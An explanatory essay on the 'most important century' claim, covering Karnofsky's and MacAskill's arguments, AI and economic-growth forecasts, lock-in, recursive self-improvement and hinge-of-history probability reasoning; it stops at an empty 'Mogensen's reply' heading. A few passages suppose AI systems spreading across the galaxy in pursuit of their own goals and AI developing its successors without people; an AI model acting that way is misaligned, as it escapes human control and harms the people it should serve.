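# The "most important century" claim and its effects on people in AI safety communities

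## What do people mean by "the most important century"?

The "most important century" is the claim that the twenty-first century could shape the future more than any other, through the development of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky named it in a 2021 series of blog posts. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and the foundation Open Philanthropy. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Many people who work on preventing disasters from AI believe some version of the claim, and some of them conclude that little else matters. Whether the claim is true is a separate question from how believing it affects people, since even a true belief can wear them out.

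### The communities and their vocabulary

The claim developed in a few overlapping movements. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded its main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, at Oxford in 2011. The movement's driving observation, according to the *CEA press kit*, is that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. Some effective altruists later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority; strong longtermism holds that it is the main one. The rationalist community formed around blogs, above all LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Rationalists try to reason better using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and they were discussing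 the dangers of AI long before most people were.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, campaigners and forum members who work to prevent disaster from advanced AI. Many of them came through EA or the rationalist movement, but the community no longer depends on those movements. It is still small, with roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) described EA as at a crossroads alongside a rising AI safety movement, with some people expecting EA to fade away.

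These groups share some terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, for instance to a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Lock-in is when values or institutions become so stable that later generations cannot change them. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and the AI transition is the period in which such AI arrives and the world adjusts to it. "Transformative AI" is the term of Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The foundation explains in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* that it wanted to classify AI by its effect on the world and leave aside questions such as whether a machine could be conscious.

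The last term is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living At The Hinge Of History?*, considers whether to spend money now or pass it on. In the example, the best use of the money today is worth 1 unit of good, while a person in the future has a 50% chance of finding a use worth 2 units and otherwise finds one worth 0.5. Passing the money on then has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so it is better than spending today. If the chance of the better use is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, and spending today is better. Even a small probability can add a lot to expected value when the stakes are enormous, so a longtermist can act on the "most important century" claim while thinking it probably false.

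### From Parfit to Karnofsky

The philosophical form of the idea is older than the worry about AI. The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He returned to the idea in *On What Matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that two centuries of scientific discovery had changed the world faster than ever before, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely, he thought, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. The abstract of MacAskill's paper includes Parfit's practical conclusion: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history."

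Parfit went further in a 2015 talk at Oxford. He said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, because only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation and humans could still "blow it". He also gave a short argument for the claim. A large asteroid, for example, could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and the danger falls once some people live elsewhere. MacAskill points out that Parfit's books assert the claim while discussing other topics and do not argue for it.

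None of these remarks mentions AI. They fit what MacAskill calls the Time of Perils view, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. According to this view, humanity can now destroy itself but doesn't yet have the wisdom or the settlements on other planets that would make it safe. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) develops the view at length. The other argument for the same conclusion is based on lock-in, and MacAskill associates it with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On their view, whoever or whatever controls the first AI far beyond human ability may determine how the rest of the future goes.

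The phrase was in print before Karnofsky's series, which began at the end of June 2021. Piper (2019) used it in a headline at the news site Vox, *Is this the most important century in human history?*, about three weeks after MacAskill published his doubts about the idea on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In the summary on his blog, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky argues that AI that speeds up science could bring a strange, galaxy-wide future much sooner than people imagine, and that such AI will probably arrive this century. His version narrows Parfit's "few centuries" to one, and a general worry about technological power to a worry mostly about AI.

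### Karnofsky's two meanings

Karnofsky's claims depend on a kind of AI he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), meaning systems that can do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. His Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* distinguishes two things the phrase could mean if PASTA arrives.

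On the first meaning, this century is the best chance that humans as we know them will ever have to shape what comes after them. Civilisation could end, or change so much that people like us make up a tiny part of the population or none of it. This could happen through "digital people", conscious minds that run as software. They could copy themselves and work far faster than anyone could follow, so the first of them, and the virtual conditions they started in, might matter for a very long time. It could also happen through AI systems that spread across the galaxy in pursuit of their own goals. The claim is relative to a species, and Karnofsky suggests that chimpanzees may have had their most important century when humans began to emerge. Earlier centuries also helped shape whatever this one leads to, but he argues in a footnote that the effects of those earlier actions were too chaotic for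 anyone to predict, whereas people close to the transition have some chance of steering it.

In the second, broader meaning, this could be the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, human or not. Whatever comes to run the world might build very stable civilisations with locked-in values and fill the galaxy with them for billions of years. The claim would be true in this sense if enough of this lock-in happens before 2100.

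Karnofsky gives the first meaning at least a 50% chance and the second at least 25%, assuming that something like PASTA arrives this century. He says these numbers are rough. In 2021 he put the chance of PASTA arriving this century at about two in three, which brings the estimates to about 33% for the first meaning and 17% for the second. His own summary was a 15–30% chance that the claim holds in one sense or the other. Even the top of that range is well below 50%, so when Karnofsky named the "most important century", he thought this century was probably not the most important one.

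He also accepts that similar claims could be made about other periods. The first bacteria, he writes, might have claimed to live in the most important five-billion-year period, someone in the Scientific Revolution in the most important millennium, and some digital person in 2080 in the most important decade. All of them could be right if history keeps speeding up.

### The argument over the name

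Some readers thought the name was a mistake. They made their case mostly in the comments on *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021), an August post about how much evidence such a forecast needs. One reader objected that the series tended to conflate two claims: that transformative AI will arrive before 2100, and that no other century matters as much as this one. Even if AI brings a change as big as the industrial revolution, the reader argued, the probability that this century is the most important could vary by a factor of ten depending on how many more changes of that size happen before civilisation settles down. That would make little difference to what anyone should do now. The stronger claim is also easier to dismiss as speculation. It requires this century to matter more than past ones as well as future ones, and the world wars or the Cold War may have offered better chances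 to influence how AI would turn out. The reader wanted the series to argue only that AI will be "really, really big".

Another commenter defended the stronger claim, arguing that AI only has to speed things up enough for a large share of all remaining growth and technological change to fall within the same hundred years. It does not have to be a bigger event than everything after it. The commenter saw no good argument for putting the chance of such a speed-up as low as 10%.

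Karnofsky correctly replied that he had given the two claims separate probabilities. But he admitted that he had struggled with the name, and said he kept it because "extraordinarily important century" did not convey how strong the claim was. He explains on Cold Takes that he had "largely chosen" the phrase as a wake-up call. He would still think the series had been right about what mattered if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

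A different complaint came from a reader who disliked the post's final paragraph because it equated living in the most important century with people needing to act to save the world. This reader was objecting to the step from describing a period to telling the people living in it what to do, not to any claim about probabilities. In *An Embarrassing Confession*, the blogger benarmus, a history student, accepts that calling one's own time the most important in history is less an observation than an appeal to the listener to act, and makes the appeal anyway.

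A commenter on *The most important century*, an animated version of the series, asked whether it would affect our choices if this turned out to be only the 17th most important century. It is hard to see how it would for someone deciding whether to work on AI. The ranking matters a good deal, though, to someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it for a later generation, because that choice depends on how the present compares with the future. The superlative also affects how the claim feels, which was Karnofsky's reason for using it.

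### Who believes it, and how firmly

Nobody seems to have surveyed the AI safety community on this exact question, so the evidence is patchy. The usual starting point is MacAskill's impression, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), that EAs who accepted longtermism generally gave more than a 10% chance to this being the most influential century ever, and that many longtermists he knew would go above 30%. He found it striking how often people held both views, since neither implies the other. Someone can think that the far future matters most and that the decisive moment is centuries away, as MacAskill himself leaned toward thinking at the time.

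The EA Forum's *Hinge of history* entry lists Parfit, Ord and Karnofsky as explicit supporters and finds the view arguably implicit in Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In an informal Twitter poll, about 900 people split almost evenly between yes, no and maybe, but they were not a random sample. Longtermism has had a mixed reception within EA. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* called its EA respondents lukewarm about longtermism, mainly because of their answers to one statement approving of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and another saying that those causes should be its primary focus. Another researcher replied with a separate measure, a direct question about the importance of the long-term future. The two measures can give different results because a person can accept the philosophy and dislike what the movement has done with it.

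Belief in the claim has probably grown stronger since 2019, and MacAskill is the best-documented case. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and that the next five or ten years "really are a special time". He added that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, do not share many of his current views.

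### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A person who says "this is the most important century" may mean that this time is important, that this problem is important, that this group is important, or that they themselves are important. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Parfit and Karnofsky argue that we live in an important time. To identify a problem worth working on, one also has to show that somebody can do something about it. MacAskill notes that if the risk of extinction were high but nobody could reduce it, the fact would be only of historical interest and wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. An important time also brings more than one problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, predicts that the AI transition will bring new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings with moral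 claims.

When Karnofsky writes that "we" have the chance to affect huge numbers of people to come, he means "the people living in this century", which is everybody. *This could be the most important century*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents the idea to readers with a short list of priorities, and here the focus moves to a particular group in a way that is easy to miss. The list includes research on AI alignment, meaning work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and "building communities who take this idea seriously", with effective altruism as the example. That may be good advice, since few people work on these problems. But it also assumes that this particular community makes things go better than they would without it, and the importance of the century is no evidence for that.

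The largest leap is to "I am important", because people can live in an influential period without having any influence themselves. MacAskill's example is a farmer in the Central African Republic, who may live at the most influential time in history and have no way to act on that. A person's influence also depends on how many other people are alive. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but the seventeenth had about a fifth as many people, so one person then could have had more effect. Influence in MacAskill's sense also requires knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but could not have known it, had none. Karnofsky similarly says that people can have a huge impact "if we can make sense of the situation enough to find helpful actions", and he calls that a big "if". He writes on Cold Takes that his own reaction was to feel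 "underqualified and ignorant about what to do next".

By May 2026, Jack Clark was asking in *Import AI 458*, "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?" (Clark, 2026). The singularity is the point at which AI drives change faster than people can follow. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has better grounds than almost anyone for thinking that his decisions affect how the transition goes. A student who reads his newsletter may come away with the same question without having those grounds.

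## Why do they think this century could be decisive?

Karnofsky reduced his series to three claims in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*. The first is that people could eventually build a stable, largely digital civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. The second is that progress that seems to need 100,000 years could take ten, or even one, if machines did the work of scientists and engineers. The third is that AI capable of this work will probably arrive this century. Karnofsky doubted all this for years because it sounded so wild, so he also uses economic growth to argue that the present is already a very unusual time.

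### Present growth cannot last

According to 80,000 Hours, the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history. Since the industrial revolution it has grown by more than 2% a year. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if 2% growth continued. The economy would double about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 1.02⁸²⁰⁰ times its present size, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Energy would limit growth sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

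Growth must therefore change at some point. It could slow down, it could speed up until it hits physical limits, or a catastrophe could end it. Karnofsky concludes that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* extends the point to the galaxy. Even if settlement of other stars is 100,000 years away, people alive now live in the very short period when an almost lifeless galaxy begins to fill with life.

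Karnofsky wrote *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* to answer readers who objected that an economy can grow without more matter, because people can keep inventing things they value more. He had already accepted in the original post that some technology might support whole civilisations on a single atom, but he thought this would take a bigger transformation than everything in history so far, so life would not go on as it is now even if growth continued.

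The bigger problem is that 8,200 years is 82 centuries, and the calculation gives no reason to pick this one. An essay on the EA Forum similarly objects that Karnofsky never explains why a century of fast growth should be more likely to produce transformative AI. The growth argument does remove one reason for ignoring the rest of the series, which is the feeling that growth of a few percent a year is the natural state of the world.

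### How AI could speed everything up

The case for a sudden acceleration depends on a feedback loop. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky illustrates it with eight people who share eight units of food and have one idea each. Every idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5, so the eight ideas raise it to 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units. That feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. He thinks the economy worked roughly like this for most of history. The loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children and extra resources made people richer instead of increasing their number.

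AI could restore the feedback loop between resources and ideas. If a system can do everything human researchers do (Karnofsky's PASTA), more resources mean more computers, which run more AI researchers, whose ideas produce more resources. In standard growth models, this loop sends productivity to infinity within the century. Karnofsky reads "infinity" as the fastest growth possible before the economy hits its limits. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

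David Roodman of Open Philanthropy got a similar answer by fitting a curve to the whole of economic history and extending it, which put the explosion between 2043 and 2065. But recent economic history is evidence against this forecast. One commenter on Karnofsky's August 2021 forecasting post noted that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% a year to about 3%. Before then, apart from brief fluctuations, growth had always sped up over three doublings. Karnofsky agreed that this mattered. He replied that he might give a growth explosion this century only a 5–10% chance based on economic trends alone, so his case depended almost entirely on his beliefs about AI.

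In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His basic reason was that human brains already do research and are made of cheap materials, so it should be possible to build something else that does research. No AI model at that time performed even 1% as many computations as a brain, but researchers would soon be able to afford one that performed as many. Another Open Philanthropy forecast used only how long people had been trying to build human-level AI, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not succeeded. It estimated an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

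### Why the results might last

A burst of progress would make this century decisive for billions of years only if something also stopped later generations from undoing its effects. Many emperors and dictators have wanted to keep their societies from changing, but none has succeeded. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky explains that rulers die, new generations have different values, no government can watch everyone, and droughts and shortages upset even well-run states. Elected governments also usually want to improve things more than they want to preserve them.

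Technology could weaken all of these causes of change, most obviously in a society of digital people, who need not age. Whoever controlled the computers they lived on could monitor everything they did, store several copies of anything important and restore any copy that had changed. In the extreme case, a virtual society would reset itself whenever features its rulers wanted to keep began to change. Karnofsky adds that a society that has not locked itself in can always do so later, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it permanent.

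War is harder to abolish because a government with total control at home can still be overthrown from outside, as the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out to Karnofsky. He replies that the first country to develop PASTA might turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries' lead. Rival powers might also divide the galaxy between them, or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If competition did continue, it might still have a predictable result, a galaxy full of beings that do little except work and fight for resources.

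Karnofsky calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", which is fair. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year would last about a million years on average, so lasting billions of years would require a chance thousands of times smaller. Digital copying might preserve data that reliably, but it has no track record of preserving a society. Even if lock-in is impossible, the first of his two meanings of "most important century" still stands, because this could be humans' last chance to shape what replaces them.

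Based on his 2021 numbers, the first meaning has about a 1 in 3 chance of being true and the second about 1 in 6. He did not make this rough calculation himself, but it includes his two-thirds chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100. If that arrival were certain, the chances would rise only to 1 in 2 and 1 in 4, because AI progress alone would leave the later steps uncertain.

### How the forecasts have fared

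So far the AI forecast looks too cautious. In 2021, Karnofsky used speech recognition and image classification to show how far AI had come. Three and a half years later, a reader told him that a 10% chance by 2036 now seemed "incredibly low".

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier forecasters had expected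 this in 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

AI is also doing more of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described how early versions of the model had helped to build the finished one. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which many OpenAI researchers and engineers call their job "fundamentally different" from what it was two months before. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year AI coding agents took off there.

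If this continues, AI may eventually design and develop its own successors without people, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome isn't inevitable. Its co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 5, 2026* (2026). In 2025, MacAskill already took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years. Both forecasts are far more aggressive than anything Karnofsky wrote in 2021, though neither is quite about PASTA, which would have to automate chemistry, medicine and engineering as well as AI research.

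The Open Philanthropy reports that Karnofsky relied on define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. The economy is not growing that fast yet. The US government's revised estimate of November 2026 put output growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%, which is fast for a rich country and partly due to investment in AI itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was only 2.1% higher than a year before.

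These figures are a weaker test of Karnofsky's view than they seem, because he expects the explosion only once AI can do almost all research. Before that point, he would predict ordinary growth, and so would someone who expects no explosion. The advances in mathematics are also limited as evidence. A mathematician's AI can work at full speed because a computer checks the result, whereas most of science requires slower steps such as building laboratories or recruiting patients.

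### Will something hold the explosion back?

Karnofsky considers full automation the weakest point in his series. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he concedes that if AI automated 99% of research but could not run the experiments, or had to wait for a regulator before running them, the last 1% might slow everything down, and that he has not shown otherwise. He replies that AI need not automate the whole economy. It might be enough to automate the development of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since together these could produce ever more energy, materials and computing power.

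In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in detail against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence and that its defenders have not provided it. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he does not say that such a rapid increase is physically impossible.

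One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also argues that physical limits and bottlenecks will slow AI down, and that adding computing power improves performance less than people assume. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

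Thorstad also warns against extending growth curves into the future. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would reach infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Roodman's curve for the economy could fail in the same way.

Bottlenecks are a serious objection, but the limit they put on the speed of research can still be very high. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up and the rest cannot, so the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. If only 1% of the time spent on research could not be sped up, research could go up to 100 times faster, fitting a century of discoveries into a year. The limit would be little more than three times faster if waiting for experiments and approvals took up 30% of the time. Nobody has good figures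 for these shares across the sciences, and they probably differ a lot between mathematics and medicine.

Scarcer ideas would prevent an explosion only if the work needed for each doubling of AI's abilities grew at least as fast as the number of AI researchers. Suppose that each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, and that the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The total never reaches four years, however many doublings there are, so progress keeps speeding up until something physical stops it. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and progress slows down.

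One of Thorstad's own examples falls on the explosive side of that line. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Over about 21 doublings, that means each one took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If the number of researchers had doubled along with the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated. So the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself refute the case for explosive growth, though AI research may not behave the same way, and factories and power stations don't double just because there are more researchers. Another commenter on the EA Forum replied to Thorstad that standard growth models predict explosive growth, even with diminishing returns, if AI can do most useful work and people can keep adding more AI.

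*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a colleague, gives a fuller response. They distinguish the strong version of the singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad attacks, from a weak version. The weak version is much easier to defend, and they consider it nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also give a mathematical model of when the strong version would hold.

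The discussion under their announcement focused on the model's assumption that twice as much computing power gives twice as much research. A critic objected that copies of one AI are not like separate people, who bring different ideas and training. The co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top lab, and argued that her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less talented people. The critic thought this might work for a few copies, but a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots. The critic has a point about large numbers of copies, and the companies' growing use of AI agents may soon provide some evidence.

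Karnofsky's argument could hold even if much of this criticism is correct, because it requires science to speed up enormously but doesn't require an AI thousands of times more intelligent than Einstein. Thorstad distinguishes the claim he criticizes from weaker economic claims, which he finds highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the explosion for a different reason. They distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. A company can release a new model in a day, but a hospital may need years to reorganise around it. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan therefore describes AI's transformative effects as unfolding "over decades". On jobs, he expects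 everything to change "yet mostly stay the same".

On this view, the effects of AI depend on complicated interactions between the technology and its users, so nobody can infer them from the technology's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

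*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on Substack, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. A slow start is poor evidence about the eventual effects, because the economic feedback loop would also begin slowly. Diffusion matters less if the first users of AI systems that do research are AI companies, which have every reason to adopt them immediately. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code shows how fast such adoption can be, but it does not yet show an AI company making discoveries eight times as fast.

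There may be less disagreement about dates than the name "AI as normal technology" suggests. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, takes Narayanan's comments to imply steady progress to something very much like human-level AI over the next few decades. If that reading is right, Narayanan could accept Karnofsky's forecast of capable AI by 2100 and still reject the burst of progress that is supposed to follow. A slower transition would give governments and the public time to correct mistakes and make it harder for one company or country to gain a permanent lead.

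### Is the claim too vague to refute?

The EA Forum essay that criticised the growth argument also makes a more basic objection. It argues that Karnofsky never says how to measure the importance of a century, so a critic cannot show that this one falls short. The series opens by saying that this "could" be the most important century without giving a probability, and it presents numbers later in a fairly unsystematic way. His first definition calls the century important "due to" a transition that the series still has to argue for. Readers can agree with the general idea while doubting most of the precise claims it might stand for. Details such as digital people make the story more vivid, but every extra condition makes it less likely. The critic declines to list specific errors, because a critic would have to repair the argument before attacking it.

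This is largely right about the title. Karnofsky says he cares less about whether the title comes true than about whether the series points to badly neglected issues, and it is hard to imagine what would prove him wrong by that standard.

The complaint is less fair to the individual steps of the argument, most of which could be shown to be wrong. If AI had stalled after 2021, the forecast of capable AI would now look bad, but AI has kept improving, including at mathematics and coding. The prediction of explosive growth will be in trouble if AI comes to do nearly all research and the world economy still grows by a few percent a year. The complaint applies best to lock-in, because no achievement in mathematics or coding can show whether a society could keep itself unchanged for billions of years, and nobody alive today is likely to find out.

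## Is it suspicious to find oneself at the decisive moment?

MacAskill's main objection to the claim does not depend on anything about AI. *Are We Living At The Hinge Of History?* argues that, before considering any evidence, the probability that the most influential people who will ever live are alive now is too low for any argument made so far to overcome. MacAskill therefore thinks that people who conclude they live at the hinge of history are more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

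### Influence as a reason to spend now

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good a person can do then by spending a fixed amount of resources directly instead of investing them. Investing includes recruiting more altruists as well as saving money. He chose this definition because he wants to know whether to give now or later. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it earns one percentage point more than the world economy grows, its share of the economy grows sevenfold over the same period. Longtermists can wait two centuries, so they need a good reason to spend anything today, such as living at an exceptionally influential time.

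MacAskill measures people's influence by their opportunities, whether or not they take them. He imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have talked him out of politics. That person would have been highly influential even if they had done nothing.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people ever (the top million, say) out of an astronomical number. He acknowledges that this is bolder than Parfit's remark about the next few centuries. He prefers it because if the best time to spend money is a century away, the right policy today is still to save.

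### Perfectly ordered cards

MacAskill's first argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, which he takes from Bostrom. Under this assumption, people should reason, before they have other evidence, as if they were a random sample from everyone who ever lives. For example, someone in Scotland would start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people. If humanity settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, each with a population like Earth's, a trillion trillion people are still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as drawing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

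People rightly believe improbable things all the time. Anyone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards gets an order that had about a 1 in 10⁶⁸ chance of coming up, and has no reason to doubt it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit, it is much more likely that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a result like this "fishy" because it would be very unlikely if the pack had been shuffled, but quite likely on another assumption that isn't far-fetched.

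The other assumption in the hinge of history case is that people reason badly about their own time. They can see the importance of current events much more easily than they can imagine future technologies. MacAskill adds that people who want the world to do more about extinction, himself included, have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

### Working out the odds

MacAskill put rough numbers on the argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post that grew into the paper. He assumed an expected future of about a million centuries and counted only the first 100,000, because later centuries have less future left to influence. This gives a prior probability, before considering the evidence, of 1 in 100,000 that the present century is the most influential.

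Raising the probability of a claim from 1 in 100,000 to 10% takes evidence that is about 11,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio is called the Bayes factor. By Bayes' rule, the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by the Bayes factor, equal the odds after. Here the odds go from 1 to 99,999 to 1 to 9, so the factor is 99,999 ÷ 9. MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive".

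He also estimated how strong the evidence really is. Suppose that people at the true hinge of history would certainly see what looks like good evidence for it, and that people in one ordinary century out of a hundred would see equally good evidence. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thought this was generous to the claim, since the Reformation, the two world wars and the births of several religions might all have looked decisive at the time. His own credence in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, though he wrote that this range "feels very made-up and very unstable". The later paper says only that the claim is "quite unlikely", and a reader on the EA Forum regretted the missing numbers in *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*

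The answer depends almost entirely on the prior. If early centuries are much more likely to be decisive than late ones, this century might start at 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 11 (99 ÷ 9) would then be enough to raise the probability to 10%, and a factor of 100 would raise it to about 50%.

### Do early centuries have better odds?

Ord replied under the 2019 post that he agreed no evidence could overcome MacAskill's prior, but he argued that the prior was wrong. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and if either happens early, it rules out a decisive moment later. Even if every century that arrives is equally dangerous, such an event is more likely to come in an early century than in a late one, because it may already have happened before the late one begins.

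Nobody knows how dangerous a typical century is, so Ord used a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About one in twenty people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance rises to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on a variant of the rule that he liked better.

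MacAskill felt that "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat". By the same rule, the first human would have had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, the rule would give a 75% chance that the most influential person was among them, when the chance must be 100%. The answer also depends heavily on whether one starts counting at the origin of our species, the first farms or the first computers.

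Ord said he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because a strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later, whereas lock-in prevents later lock-ins. He also objected that MacAskill's prior would make extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible, whatever anyone learned about the weapons people had built. That is a good reason to doubt the 1 in 100,000 figure. But Ord admitted that his own rule, applied to centuries, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened already.

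In a footnote to the paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He accepts that people who live early are more likely to be influential, but he would count this as evidence instead of building it into the prior. Both approaches give the same result, as long as nobody counts earliness twice.

Karnofsky replies that fast economic growth already makes the present unusual, even before considering AI. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he says some of his other evidence, such as the forecast based on how long people had been trying to build human-level AI, mainly serves to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof". A commenter on the 2019 post measured history by growth instead of years, arguing that the growth rate has already risen tenfold three or four times and that another such rise would bring more growth in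 a hundred years than in all of human history so far.

MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument against his view. He grants that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within this 10,000-year period. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance, a hundred times the prior in his post. He still objects that growth gives no reason to choose this century over the next, and this objection also applies to Karnofsky's version of the argument.

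| Starting probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Probability after evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | about 2 | 84% |

Someone who starts lower in the table because growth is fast, or because we live early, can't use the same facts again as evidence.

### Mogensen's reply

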